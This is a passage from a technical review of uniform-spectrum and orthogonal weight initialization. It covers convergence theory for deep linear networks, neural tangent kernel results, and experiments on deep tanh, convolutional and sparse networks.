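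Saxe and colleagues argue against Gaussian weights because their products stretch some directions much more than others as depth grows. They use the term dynamical isometry for the alternative, in which the product stretches nearly all directions by about the same amount. The paper also multiplies orthogonal weight matrices by an adjustable gain, which scales all their singular values equally.

Qiu and colleagues introduced the name "uniform-spectrum initialization" and its recipe based on the singular value decomposition in 2025. For Gaussian draws, the recipe gives matrices with the same distribution as PyTorch's existing orthogonal initialization with a gain of 1, but they used these matrices in a new way. Their method, POET, trains two rotations $R$ and $P$ around a fixed matrix $W_0$, so the effective weights $RW_0P$ always have the singular values of $W_0$. The stated purpose of "balancing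 spectral properties throughout training" makes sense for POET because the spectrum never changes. With an ordinary optimizer, the same initialization balances the spectrum only before the first update.

Even in POET, there may not be much left to balance. Qiu and colleagues measure the diversity of a spectrum by its entropy,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}w_i\ln w_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2},$$

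which is 1 if all $p$ singular values are equal and 0 if only one is nonzero. By random matrix theory, a 1,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrix already has an entropy of about 0.93, and a 512-by-1,376 one about 0.97. Entropy gives little weight to very small singular values, however, and those are where Gaussian and orthogonal matrices differ most.

### Which reasons require equality

The most common argument for equal singular values is that a square orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every input in the forward pass and of every gradient in the backward pass. Only matrices whose singular values all equal 1 do this exactly. But a properly scaled wide Gaussian layer already preserves the length of any fixed input to within a few percent, so exact preservation adds little for a single layer.

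A uniform spectrum matters more in a deep plain network, where the relative variances of the layers add up. If the relative variance of the squared singular values is to stay below 0.25 after 100 linear layers, each layer can contribute only 0.0025. The standard deviation of each matrix's singular values then has to stay below about 2.5 percent of their mean. With 10 layers, the limit is about 8 percent. In deep residual networks with small branches, by contrast, the shape of the spectrum hardly matters.

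A theorem in *PC Layer* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same dependence on depth. It states that gradient descent converges for certain linear networks with $L$ layers if every layer's singular values stay within fixed bounds throughout training. The singular values need not be equal, but the upper bound on the number of steps contains the factor $\kappa^{2L}$, where $\kappa$ is the typical ratio between the upper and lower bounds on the singular values. For 18 layers, this factor is about 31 if $\kappa=1.1$ and about $10^{17}$ if $\kappa=3$. Because the theorem covers the worst case, real training can be much faster than the factor for $\kappa=3$ suggests.

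Another argument is that equal singular values keep a matrix from shrinking any direction almost to zero. A lower limit on the singular values is enough for this. In a 1,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrix with a root-mean-square singular value of 1, about 31 percent of the singular values are below 0.5, and raising only those to 0.5 would reduce the condition number from thousands to 4. Near-zero singular values are also largely confined to square and nearly square matrices.

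Equal singular values also rule out a dominant direction. This is a weak reason to choose them when initializing a single large matrix, because a Gaussian matrix of that size has no dominant direction either. The benefit is greater in a deep product, because a few directions come to dominate when many Gaussian matrices are multiplied.

Finally, setting every singular value to 1 fixes the spectral norm exactly at every width, even in a tiny layer where the spectral norm of a Gaussian draw can be far from its large-width limit. But Xavier and normalized Gaussian initialization also have a stable scale, without equal singular values. And under the spectral scaling condition, the value should be much smaller than 1 in a final layer with few outputs.

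A flat spectrum at the wrong scale can still keep a network from training well. If every matrix in a 100-layer linear network has all its singular values equal to 0.95, the network has a condition number of 1 but shrinks every input to 0.6 percent of its length. Saxe and colleagues found that the critical gain for orthogonal tanh networks is 1. In networks of 100 layers with 1,000 neurons each, gains below 1 made the singular values of the input-output Jacobian extremely small, while a gain of 1.1 made them only mildly uneven. They suggested a gain just above 1. PyTorch's recommended gain for tanh is 5/3, which is far enough above the critical value to cause problems in a very deep plain network.

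### The diag(1, 2) objection

A layer with equal singular values scales all directions equally, but many tasks require a network to amplify some directions more than others. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the map $\operatorname{diag}(1,2)$, which leaves the first coordinate unchanged and doubles the second. In a linear network of square orthogonal matrices, the product of the layers is orthogonal at any depth, and multiplying it by a number $\alpha$ makes all its singular values equal to $|\alpha|$. The network can't represent the target, whose singular values are 1 and 2. Its closest approximation multiplies both coordinates by 1.5.

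This is a proof, but only for square linear layers without residual connections. With one extra hidden neuron, two matrices with equal singular values can represent the target:

$$2\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0&\sqrt{0.75}\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has perpendicular rows of length 1, and the second has perpendicular columns of length 1. Their product has unequal singular values because the first matrix maps part of the second one's output to zero. If the hidden layer is at least twice as wide as the input and output, two such matrices and a common scale factor can represent any linear map. Transformer MLPs are usually wide enough, but they have a nonlinearity between the two matrices. A residual connection can also produce unequal singular values. For example, if $Q$ is the orthogonal matrix $\operatorname{diag}(-1,1)$,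 then $1.5\,(I+\tfrac13Q)$ equals $\operatorname{diag}(1,2)$.

More generally, the restriction applies only while the spectrum stays flat. Suppose gradient descent trains a single matrix to reproduce $\operatorname{diag}(1,2)$, using a squared loss and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If it starts from the identity with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are $\operatorname{diag}(1,1.1)$ after one step and about $\operatorname{diag}(1,1.88)$ after twenty. The network loses no expressive power by starting with equal singular values. The theory of Saxe and colleagues depends on singular values being free to change, because learning in their linear networks consists largely of moving the singular values of the whole network toward those of the task.

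The spectrum loses its flatness faster with some optimizers than with others. When Adam trains a 1,000-by-1,000 orthogonal matrix on one example with a learning rate of 0.001, the first update changes every weight by 0.001 and has a single nonzero singular value, equal to 1. If the update's directions are unrelated to those of the matrix, one singular value of the weights rises to about 1.62, another falls to about 0.62, and the other 998 remain at 1. A Muon update has nearly equal singular values, so with a learning rate of 0.02 it moves each singular value of the weights by at most about 0.02. Ji and colleagues combine orthogonal initialization with this type of optimizer to train transformers without residual connections, and argue that neither is enough by itself to keep the matrices close to orthogonal.

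The objection is a serious one for methods that hold the spectrum flat. PyTorch has a separate tool that keeps a weight matrix orthogonal throughout training, and POET does the same to a square matrix that starts with a uniform spectrum. A 512-by-512 matrix has 262,144 weights. Fixing 512 different singular values removes 512 degrees of freedom, while fixing 512 equal ones removes 131,328, about half of the total. When all singular values are equal, any change made by rotating the input side could also be made by rotating the output side, so one of POET's two rotations is redundant.

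This count supports Qiu and colleagues, who suggest that a uniform spectrum gave POET the worst perplexity of the four initializations they tried because it limits expressiveness. Their other explanation is less convincing. They suggest that a uniform spectrum may lack an advantage of Gaussian matrices, whose rotational symmetry keeps the directions of the neurons well spread out. But random orthogonal matrices have the same symmetry. The neurons of a square orthogonal matrix are exactly perpendicular, and they are slightly better spread out than Gaussian neurons by the measure Qiu and colleagues use, which is the sum of the inverse distances between normalized neurons.

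Wang and colleagues conclude that weight matrices should have a moderate condition number during training but not a perfectly flat spectrum. In their language-model experiments, flattening the spectrum almost completely did worse than leaving the weights unmodified. Their method and POET both control the spectrum throughout training, so neither result is evidence against initializing with a uniform spectrum and letting an ordinary optimizer change it.

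## Convergence speed in deep linear networks

A good initial spectrum can speed up training only if its effects last through thousands of weight updates. Mathematicians have proved that they can in deep linear networks, which have weight matrices but no nonlinearities. Initializing with equal singular values has the greatest advantage over Gaussian initialization when the network is deep relative to its width.

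### Why depth matters without nonlinearities

A linear network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ computes $W_L\cdots W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same map, so depth adds no expressive power, but it changes training. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, $a$ and $b$, whose product should be 1. The loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$ is zero at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, but 0.5 halfway between them, at $(0,0)$. The loss for a single matrix is convex, so it can't rise between two minima like this. The gradient at $(0,0)$ is also zero, so training that starts close to this point moves very slowly.

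*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth in particular affects learning. They have flat regions, such as the one around $(0,0)$, but with squared loss every local minimum is global. The remaining question is how long gradient descent takes.

### The growth of one mode

Saxe and colleagues solved the case of two matrices exactly. They assumed the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and took the singular value decomposition of the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs. Each singular value $s$ of this matrix, together with its input and output directions, is a mode of the task. The network should map that input direction to that output direction with strength $s$.

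If the singular directions of the starting weights line up with each other and with the task, the modes do not affect one another. For each mode, let $a$ and $b$ be the matching singular values of the first and second matrix, so that the network's current strength is $u=ab$. Gradient descent with a small learning rate $1/\tau$ then follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

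where $t$ counts training steps. By the product rule, $\tau\,du/dt=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. The difference $a^2-b^2$ stays constant during training, so if $a$ and $b$ start equal, they remain equal, and

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u).$$

The factor $s-u$ is the remaining error, which also drives learning in a single matrix. The factor $u$ comes from depth, because the gradient for each matrix passes through the other one. When $u$ is small, learning is slow even though the error is large. The strength therefore follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau before a rapid rise. Separating the variables gives the time needed to get from $u_0$ to $u_f$:

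$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\left(\ln\frac{u_f}{s-u_f}-\ln\frac{u_0}{s-u_0}\right).$$

If the target is $s=1$ and a mode counts as learned at 0.99, a mode that starts at 0.01 takes $4.6\tau$ steps to learn, and one that starts at 0.5 takes $2.3\tau$. With a learning rate of 0.005, that is about 920 and 460 steps. The mode that starts at 0.01 takes half of its training time to reach 0.5.

Weaker modes take longer to learn. A mode that starts at 0.01 needs about seven times as many steps to come within 1 percent of its target if the target strength is 0.1 instead of 1. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), a deep linear network thus learns the singular value decomposition of the task one mode at a time. Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, even though their directions were not aligned at the start.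 They also found that a tanh network came close on the same task, but warn that this probably depends on the problem.

### More layers

With $L$ matrices whose singular values for the mode are all equal, the same calculation gives

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=L\,u^{2-2/L}(s-u).$$

For large $L$ the power of $u$ approaches 2, so the plateau lasts much longer when $u$ starts small. The factor $L$ also increases the curvature of the loss, so the largest stable learning rate falls in proportion to $1/L$, which offsets the apparent speedup from depth. The next table shows the number of steps needed to reach 0.99 for a target of 1, with a learning rate of $0.01/L$.

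| Weight matrices | Steps from 0.01 | Steps from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 390 |
| 2 | 920 | 460 |
| 10 | 5,600 | 540 |
| Limit of many | 10,800 | 560 |

Even an extremely deep network needs only about 20 percent more steps than one with two matrices after a strong start, but it needs nearly twelve times as many after a weak start. The number of steps stays bounded as depth increases in both cases, though each step takes more computation in a deeper network. A weak start is easy to produce by accident, since ten layers with a singular value of 0.63 each give a product of about 0.01.

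Saxe and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using networks of 3 to 100 layers (counting the input) with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer. At each depth, they tried twenty learning rates and kept the one that trained fastest. When the directions lined up and every mode started at 0.001, the learning time leveled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly as $1/L$.

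Saxe and colleagues then used the same setup to compare random initializations. Learning time grew with depth for independent random weights scaled to preserve the average size of signals, but not for random orthogonal matrices. The difference was modest at around six layers, a common depth at the time, and large at 100 layers. They describe the independent weights as Gaussian in one place and uniform in another, but both have practically the same spectrum in layers this wide.

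The formula helps explain the difference. The median singular value of a product of ten square Gaussian matrices is about 0.03, so many directions start on the plateau, while all singular values of an orthogonal product start at 1. Orthogonal matrices also nearly satisfy the condition on directions. When all singular values are equal, any set of perpendicular input directions can serve as singular directions, so each layer can be matched to the one before it, and only the output directions of the task remain unmatched. Because of this mismatch, the exact solution doesn't cover random orthogonal starts, and in 2013 the evidence for their depth-independent speed was experimental.

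### How wide the layers must be

The slowest known cases are extremely narrow networks. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks with one neuron per layer, which multiply their input by $w_1w_2\cdots w_L$. The loss can be any of a broad class of functions of this product, such as $(w_1\cdots w_L+1)^2$, which is lowest when the product is $-1$. Xavier initialization gives each weight mean 0 and variance 1. Shamir proved that, for Gaussian or uniform weights initialized this way and any learning rate up to $e^{cL}$, gradient descent needs at least $e^{\Omega(L)}$ steps to bring the loss within a constant $c'$ of its lowest value, with probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(L)}$. $\Omega(L)$ means at least some positive constant times $L$, and $c$ and $c'$ do not depend on depth.

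The mean square of the product is 1 at every depth, which meets the usual criterion for scale. But the average absolute value of a Gaussian weight is only 0.80, so the average absolute value of a product of 50 weights is about 0.00001. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the others, so gradient descent hardly moves. Shamir also proved that the exponential growth in the number of steps is nearly the worst possible. For squared loss and a sufficiently small learning rate, $e^{\tilde O(L)}$ steps are enough to reach any fixed accuracy, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

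Starting near 1 doesn't help if the product has to become negative, because it must pass through zero, where the gradients vanish. Shamir proved that this also takes exponential time. Orthogonal initialization can be even worse in such a network, because it sets every weight to 1 or $-1$. If the product has the wrong sign and the learning rate is small, all the weights shrink toward zero together and training never converges. Every layer here has a condition number of 1, so perfect conditioning at the start does not guarantee convergence.

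Gradient descent can usually go around such a flat region in wider networks. Shamir trained products of two to eight 25-by-25 matrices to equal minus the identity matrix, allowing up to a billion steps. Training time grew exponentially with depth when the weights started from Xavier initialization or from the identity plus very small random numbers, but not when they started from the identity plus larger random numbers. Shamir found that exponential training times were not particularly common with other loss functions.

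A guarantee for Gaussian weights came from Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. They consider squared loss, hidden layers of equal width $m$, and weights scaled to preserve the average squared length of an input. Let the columns of $X$ be the training inputs, $r$ the rank of $X$, $d_{\text{out}}$ the number of outputs, and $\Phi$ the single matrix that best fits the data. Let $\kappa_X$ be the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ divided by its smallest nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda_r$. This is a condition number of the data, not of the weights. Suppose that

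$$m\ge C\,L\,\max\Big\{r\kappa_X^3d_{\text{out}}(1+\|\Phi\|^2),\; r\kappa_X^3\ln\frac r\delta,\; \ln L\Big\},$$

where $\|\Phi\|$ is the spectral norm and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Then, for any learning rate $\eta\le d_{\text{out}}/(3L\|X^\top X\|)$, the loss $\ell(t)$ approaches its minimum $\ell^*$ according to

$$\ell(t)-\ell^*\le\Big(1-\frac{\eta L\lambda_r}{4d_{\text{out}}}\Big)^t\big(\ell(0)-\ell^*\big)$$

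with probability at least $1-\delta$. At the largest allowed learning rate, coming within $\epsilon$ of the minimum takes on the order of $\kappa_X\ln(1/\epsilon)$ steps, the same as for a single matrix. Depth no longer affects the number of steps, but the required width grows in proportion to it.

Orthogonal weights remove this last dependence on depth. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, make every layer a random matrix with equal singular values, at a scale that again preserves the average squared length of an input. Their condition is

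$$m\ge C\,\tilde r\,\kappa_X^2\Big(d_{\text{out}}(1+\|\Phi\|^2)+\ln\frac r\delta\Big),$$

where $\tilde r$ is the stable rank of the data and $m$ must also be at least the number of inputs and of outputs. With a learning rate of at most $d_{\text{out}}/(2L\|X\|^2)$, they obtain the same kind of convergence, with 2 in place of 4 in the rate. The number of layers doesn't appear in the condition on $m$.

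Both conditions require far more width than practical networks have. For data with rank 10, $\kappa_X=10$ and ten outputs, the main terms, excluding $C$ and $\|\Phi\|$, give widths of $100{,}000\,L$ for Gaussian weights and at most 10,000 for orthogonal ones. The theorems are useful for understanding how the required width scales with depth, but not for choosing the width of a particular network.

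Hu and colleagues also proved that, with Gaussian weights, a width nearly proportional to the depth $L$ is necessary for fast convergence. Suppose that the inputs and the targets $Y$ have Frobenius norms of order 1, some linear map fits the data exactly, no layer, including input and output, is wider than order $L^{1-\gamma}$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the learning rate is at most $e^{cL^\gamma}$. Then, for sufficiently large $L$, with probability at least 0.9, the loss stays between $0.4\|Y\|_F^2$ and $0.6\|Y\|_F^2$ for the first $e^{\Omega(L^\gamma)}$ steps. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of $0.5\|Y\|_F^2$, so training makes little progress during those steps.

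The cause is the same as in Shamir's networks. A Gaussian layer of width $m$ preserves the average squared length of an input, but random variation makes its typical length shrink by a factor of about $e^{-1/(2m)}$ per layer. After 200 layers, a typical input keeps about 90 percent of its length if the width is 1,000, but only about 0.003 percent if the width is 10. Orthogonal layers avoid this shrinkage because they don't have this variation.

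This shrinkage is partly due to the scale of the weights, and slightly larger weights could offset it. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the mean squared output grows no faster than a power of the depth, which holds under common initialization schemes. But larger weights would still leave the singular values of the product unequal.

Hu and colleagues tested the predictions on linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700, using 16 artificial examples with 1,024 inputs and 10 outputs each. With Gaussian weights, the width a network needed to learn within 10,000 steps grew roughly in proportion to its depth. With orthogonal weights, the required width was about the same at every depth. All the tested widths are below the theorem's minimum of 1,024 for such data, so orthogonal weights also have an advantage in networks that the proof does not cover.

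### How the benefit survives training

Du and Hu follow the network's outputs on the training examples instead of its weights. If one lists all the outputs in a vector $f$ and all the targets in a vector $y$, a small training step changes the outputs by approximately

$$\Delta f=-\eta\,P\,(f-y).$$

The matrix $P$ is a sum with one term per layer. Each term combines the product of the matrices before that layer, which carries the inputs to the layer, with the product of the matrices after it, which carries the layer's changes to the output. If the eigenvalues of $P$ stay between two fixed positive bounds, the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. Bounding the singular values of these partial products is enough to keep the eigenvalues in that range.

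With orthogonal initial weights, each partial product of the layers starts with all its singular values equal. Hu and colleagues prove that these singular values stay between 0.9 and 1.1 times their starting value throughout training, except in the product of all the layers, which has to change to fit the task. The other partial products can stay almost the same because the change is spread across all the layers, so each layer has to move only a distance proportional to $1/L$. Under the theorem's condition on width, any one matrix in a 100-layer network changes by at most about 0.1 percent of its initial singular values.

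This proves that an initial spectrum can help throughout training, but the proof covers only networks so wide that the spectra of the individual matrices hardly change. It does not apply to ordinary training, where the weights may move much further.

### Convergence with bounded singular values

Wang and colleagues allow the weights to move further and need no extreme width, but they assume what Hu and colleagues prove. Their Theorem 1 considers a linear network with squared loss in which the singular values of layer $l$ stay between $\mu_l$ and $\tau_l$ at every step, with $0<\mu_l\le1\le\tau_l$. The layer widths may first increase and then decrease, but not the other way round, so no narrow layer in the middle can block information. The training inputs must be linearly independent, which limits their number to the input dimension. Let

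$$\beta=\Big(\prod_l\tau_l\Big)^2\Big(\sqrt{2\ell(0)}+\|X\|_F\Big)L\,s_{\max}(X),\qquad \mu=\Big(\prod_l\mu_l\Big)^2s_{\min}(X)^2.$$

For any learning rate $\eta\le1/\beta$, each step then satisfies

$$\ell(t+1)\le(1-\eta\mu)\,\ell(t),$$

so the loss falls geometrically toward zero. The number $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss can curve, which determines the safe learning rate. The number $\mu$ guarantees that the gradient is not small while the loss is still large, and so rules out plateaus.

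With $\eta=1/\beta$, the speed depends on $\beta/\mu$. Let $\kappa$ be the geometric mean of the ratios $\tau_l/\mu_l$. Corollary 1 states that the loss falls to $\epsilon$ within

$$T=O\!\left(\kappa^{2L}\ln\frac{\ell(0)}{\epsilon}\right)$$

steps. The constant hidden in the $O$ depends on the data and the initial loss, and since $\beta$ contains a factor $L$, it also grows with depth.

A Gaussian 512-by-1,376 matrix has condition number $\kappa=4.1$, so for ten layers $\kappa^{2L}=4.1^{20}$ is about 1.8 trillion. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the corollary's upper bound on the number of steps needed to reduce the loss by a factor of 100 would be about 8 trillion. The bound is this loose because it combines the worst stretching of every layer, as if the weakest directions of all ten matrices lined up.

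The gap is even clearer for square Gaussian matrices, which have a median condition number of about 3,700 at width 1,000. The factor would then be about $10^{71}$ for ten layers. Yet Du and Hu proved that sufficiently wide Gaussian networks, whose square layers are at least as badly conditioned, train about as fast as a single matrix. The layers only need to preserve the few directions that the inputs occupy in the forward pass and the few output directions that gradients occupy in the backward pass. A wide Gaussian matrix preserves these well even if it shrinks vectors in some other directions almost to zero. A smaller $\kappa$ improves the guarantee, but the corollary does not show that a network with a larger $\kappa$ trains more slowly.

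Tight bounds also limit the tasks that the theorem covers. With $\kappa=1.1$ and ten layers, the factor $\kappa^{2L}$ is only 6.7. But if each layer's singular values lie between $1/\sqrt{1.1}$ and $\sqrt{1.1}$, the network can stretch an input by a factor of at most 1.61. To learn a task that requires doubling an input's length, the weights would have to leave the bounded region, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

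The theorem assumes that the bounds hold throughout training. Uniform-spectrum initialization satisfies them at step zero, but the theorem does not show that later updates preserve them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on the spectrum is a simplifying assumption, and they use the result to motivate the PC layer, which reshapes the weights' singular values during training. The theorem of Hu and colleagues is a stronger argument for choosing a particular initial spectrum.

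### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

The matrix $P$ has a counterpart in nonlinear networks, the neural tangent kernel. For a network with one output, its entry for two training examples is the dot product of two gradients, each containing the derivatives of the output for one example with respect to all the weights. A large entry means that a step that changes the output for one example also changes it considerably for the other. With squared loss and a very small learning rate, the outputs follow

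$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\eta\,\Theta\,(f-y),$$

where $\Theta$ is the kernel. If $\Theta$ stays constant, the error along an eigenvector of $\Theta$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so the kernel determines the entire course of training from a given initial output.

Earlier work had shown that, in networks with Gaussian weights, the neural tangent kernel approaches a fixed matrix as the layers become infinitely wide, and that training no longer changes it. Huang, Du and Xu (2020) proved in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization* that orthogonal weights of the same scale give the same limiting kernel, which also stays constant during training if the learning rate is below a critical value. At width $n$, training changes the kernel by at most order $1/\sqrt n$ in both cases. Orthogonal initialization therefore can't speed up training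 in this limit, often called the lazy regime because each weight hardly moves.

The limiting kernel depends on the weights only through their scale, because a very wide random layer has almost the same effect on any fixed set of inputs whether or not its singular values are equal. For a linear network that preserves average signal size and has no biases, the recursion of Huang and colleagues gives a kernel $L$ times that of a single matrix. A learning rate proportional to $1/L$ cancels this factor, which agrees with the step count of Du and Hu.

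This is consistent with the advantage that Hu and colleagues proved. The kernel result applies when depth is fixed and width goes to infinity, and in that limit Gaussian networks are also wide enough to train quickly. The orthogonal advantage appears when depth is not small compared with width.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues support this division. They trained a five-layer tanh network of width 800 on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with a learning rate of 0.001, and a nine-layer ReLU network of width 1,600 on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.00001. In both cases, the curves for Gaussian and orthogonal weights nearly coincided.

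They then tested tanh networks of 50 to 200 layers outside the lazy regime, scaling the weights and biases to keep the neurons in the nearly linear part of tanh. For a range of learning rates, they counted the steps until accuracy on CIFAR-10 first exceeded 25 percent. Networks with orthogonal weights took fewer steps, by a small margin at low learning rates and a larger one at high rates. At a fixed width of 400, the margin also grew with depth. Because both kinds of weights had the same scale, this suggests that the shape of the singular-value spectrum caused the difference.

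An accuracy of 25 percent is not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing, so these counts mainly measure how quickly training gets started. In a longer run of 50,000 steps with 100 layers, a width of 400 and a learning rate of 0.01, the orthogonal network learned faster and ended with higher accuracy on new images.

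## Training experiments with nonlinear networks

The best-controlled experiments on initial spectra, from 2017 and 2018, used very deep plain tanh networks, a design practitioners have since largely abandoned in favor of networks with residual connections. Most recent experiments use transformers and often change the scale of the weights along with the shape of the spectrum, which makes the results harder to interpret.

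### Fully connected networks

In 2017, Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10. They compared orthogonal and Gaussian weights in three settings, all of them critical, so the mean squared singular value of the input-output Jacobian started at 1. Within each setting, the two kinds of weights had the same scale and differed only in the shape of their spectra. The last two columns give the variance of the Jacobian's squared singular values, calculated from the formula for wide networks.

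| Nonlinearity | Mean squared singular value of the weights | Variance, orthogonal | Variance, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, nearly linear | 1.05 | about 1 | about 201 |
| Tanh, strongly curved | 2 | about 100 | about 300 |
| ReLU | 2 | 200 | 400 |

The nearly linear tanh network learned much faster with orthogonal weights, which reduce the variance in that network by a factor of about 200. In the other two settings, where the reduction is threefold or less, the choice of weights made little difference.

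Pennington and colleagues took unusual care with learning rates, searching for the best one separately for each combination of nonlinearity, initialization and optimizer. They averaged the results over 30 networks. The ranking was the same with plain gradient descent, momentum, RMSProp and Adam. In the nearly linear network, switching from Gaussian to orthogonal weights mattered more than switching optimizers. They report that this network learned several orders of magnitude faster than the slowest ReLU network, but the two also differ in nonlinearity and weight scale, so the difference in speed can't be attributed to the spectrum alone.

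The speedup came largely from higher learning rates. Networks closer to isometry could be trained with larger steps, so a comparison at a single low learning rate could miss most of the benefit. For orthogonal tanh networks, the number of steps needed to reach 25 percent accuracy grew only as the square root of depth. Learning speed and test accuracy both peaked when the neurons' summed inputs started with a small but nonzero variance, rather than when the network started as close to isometry as possible.

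### Orthogonal convolutions

Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position. Each position holds a vector with one entry per channel. A 3-by-3 kernel consists of nine weight matrices, one for the position itself and one for each of its eight neighbors. To compute the output at a position, the layer multiplies the nine vectors by these matrices and adds the results. The layer is a linear map of the whole image, so it has singular values. However, setting them all to 1 by the usual method would generally produce a map that no 3-by-3 kernel can represent.

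Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) describe two ways around this in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*. The simpler one, delta-orthogonal initialization, puts a random orthogonal matrix at the center of the 3×3 kernel and zeros everywhere else. At first the layer rotates the vector at each position without using the neighboring vectors. Training can then make the other weights nonzero.

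The other construction uses the whole kernel. Let $P$ be a random projection, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace of the channels, and let $S_1$ shift the image vertically by one position, with whatever leaves one edge returning at the opposite edge. The map $P+(I-P)S_1$ leaves one part of every vector in place and moves the perpendicular part to the neighboring position. Neither part changes length, so the total length of the signal stays the same. Combining this with a horizontal shift $S_2$ and a second projection $Q$ gives

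$$\big(P+(I-P)S_1\big)\big(Q+(I-Q)S_2\big),$$

which multiplies out to a 2-by-2 kernel. A second factor of this kind, with new projections, enlarges it to 3-by-3, and a random orthogonal matrix mixes the channels. All singular values of the result are 1.

Xiao and colleagues compared this spread-out orthogonal kernel with a critical Gaussian kernel of the same weight variance in a 4,000-layer tanh network trained on MNIST. With the Gaussian kernel, accuracy was still below 60 percent after 90,000 steps, or about 60 passes through the data. With the orthogonal kernel, test accuracy exceeded 60 percent after one pass and reached 95 percent after 10,000 steps. They don't mention tuning the learning rates separately, but tuning alone seems unlikely to close a gap this large.

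Networks of very different depths with spread-out orthogonal kernels could fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but their test accuracy fell as depth increased. It was about 70 percent at 2,048 layers, and the 8,192-layer network was only slightly better than a fully connected one. Xiao and colleagues explain that each layer averages the signal's statistics over neighboring positions, so spatial patterns fade with depth. Delta-orthogonal kernels avoid this averaging, and with them a 10,000-layer network reached 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99 percent on MNIST. The number of passes needed for training didn't depend on depth.

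Both orthogonal kernels have exactly the same singular values, so the spectrum can't explain this difference in test accuracy. Gaussian kernels showed the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues shifted the weight variance in steps from the whole kernel to its center, and deep networks generalized better with concentrated kernels, although this shift does not change the limiting spectrum.

Orthogonal kernels made it possible to train networks thousands of layers deep, but the extra depth had no practical advantage because test accuracy leveled off at tens or hundreds of layers. The 82 percent accuracy was partly due to reducing image resolution early in the network to limit computation. A 50-layer network without that reduction reached 89.9 percent.

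### Sparse networks

Some researchers set most of a network's weights to zero before training and keep them there. Deleting nonzero entries from an orthogonal matrix means its singular values no longer all equal 1. Nowak, Gniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Sparser, Better, Deeper, Stronger*, build matrices that are exactly orthogonal at any sparsity. They start from the identity matrix and multiply it by random rotations, each of which mixes only two coordinates, until the desired share of entries is nonzero.

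One experiment used plain tanh networks with 1,000 layers and 12.5 percent of their weights. The fully connected network had 128 neurons per layer and was trained on MNIST, and the convolutional network had 128 channels and was trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy for networks in which every layer keeps the same share of its weights, and for networks that keep all their weights.

| Initial weights | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 |
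|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, then randomly thinned | 11.35% | 10.00% |
| Thinned, then adjusted toward orthogonality | 95.52% | 33.35% |
| Exactly orthogonal and sparse | 96.11% | 76.87% |
| Orthogonal, no weights removed | 97.51% | 80.71% |

Accuracy in the first row is no better than guessing, but much of that failure is due to the reduced scale of the matrices. Randomly deleting 87.5 percent of the weights reduces the mean squared singular value of each matrix to an eighth of its original value. Over 1,000 nearly linear layers, the mean square of the signal would shrink by a factor of about $10^{903}$. None of the variants only rescales the remaining weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the spectrum's shape.

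Exact orthogonality made little difference in the fully connected network, where the approximate version was less than one percentage point behind. It failed in the convolutional network because the adjustment treats the kernel as one flat matrix. Nowak and colleagues point out that making this matrix orthogonal does not guarantee that the convolution preserves length, since neighboring positions reuse the same inputs.

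They also trained more common image networks with 10 percent of the weights, testing five rules for distributing the remaining weights on each of six combinations of architecture and dataset. Exactly orthogonal weights had higher average accuracy than ordinary thinned ones in 23 of the 30 cases. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, the gains were all below one percentage point. In a few other cases, ordinary thinning failed badly and the orthogonal version did not. For example, the accuracy of one VGG-16 network improved from 33 to 93 percent. The orthogonal method also changes which weights remain, so these gains may not come entirely from the singular values.

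### Null results with residual connections and normalization

For comparison, Nowak and colleagues trained the same architectures with all their weights. Here the orthogonal start had no measurable effect on final accuracy.

| Network and data | Usual initialization | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 92.68 ± 0.19 | 92.73 ± 0.33 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.01 ± 0.23 | 92.59 ± 0.87 |
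| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 92.52 ± 0.47 | 92.79 ± 0.85 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.84 ± 0.08 | 92.84 ± 0.23 |
| EfficientNet, Tiny ImageNet | 52.98 ± 0.43 | 53.05 ± 0.73 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 70.25 ± 1.66 | 70.93 ± 1.63 |

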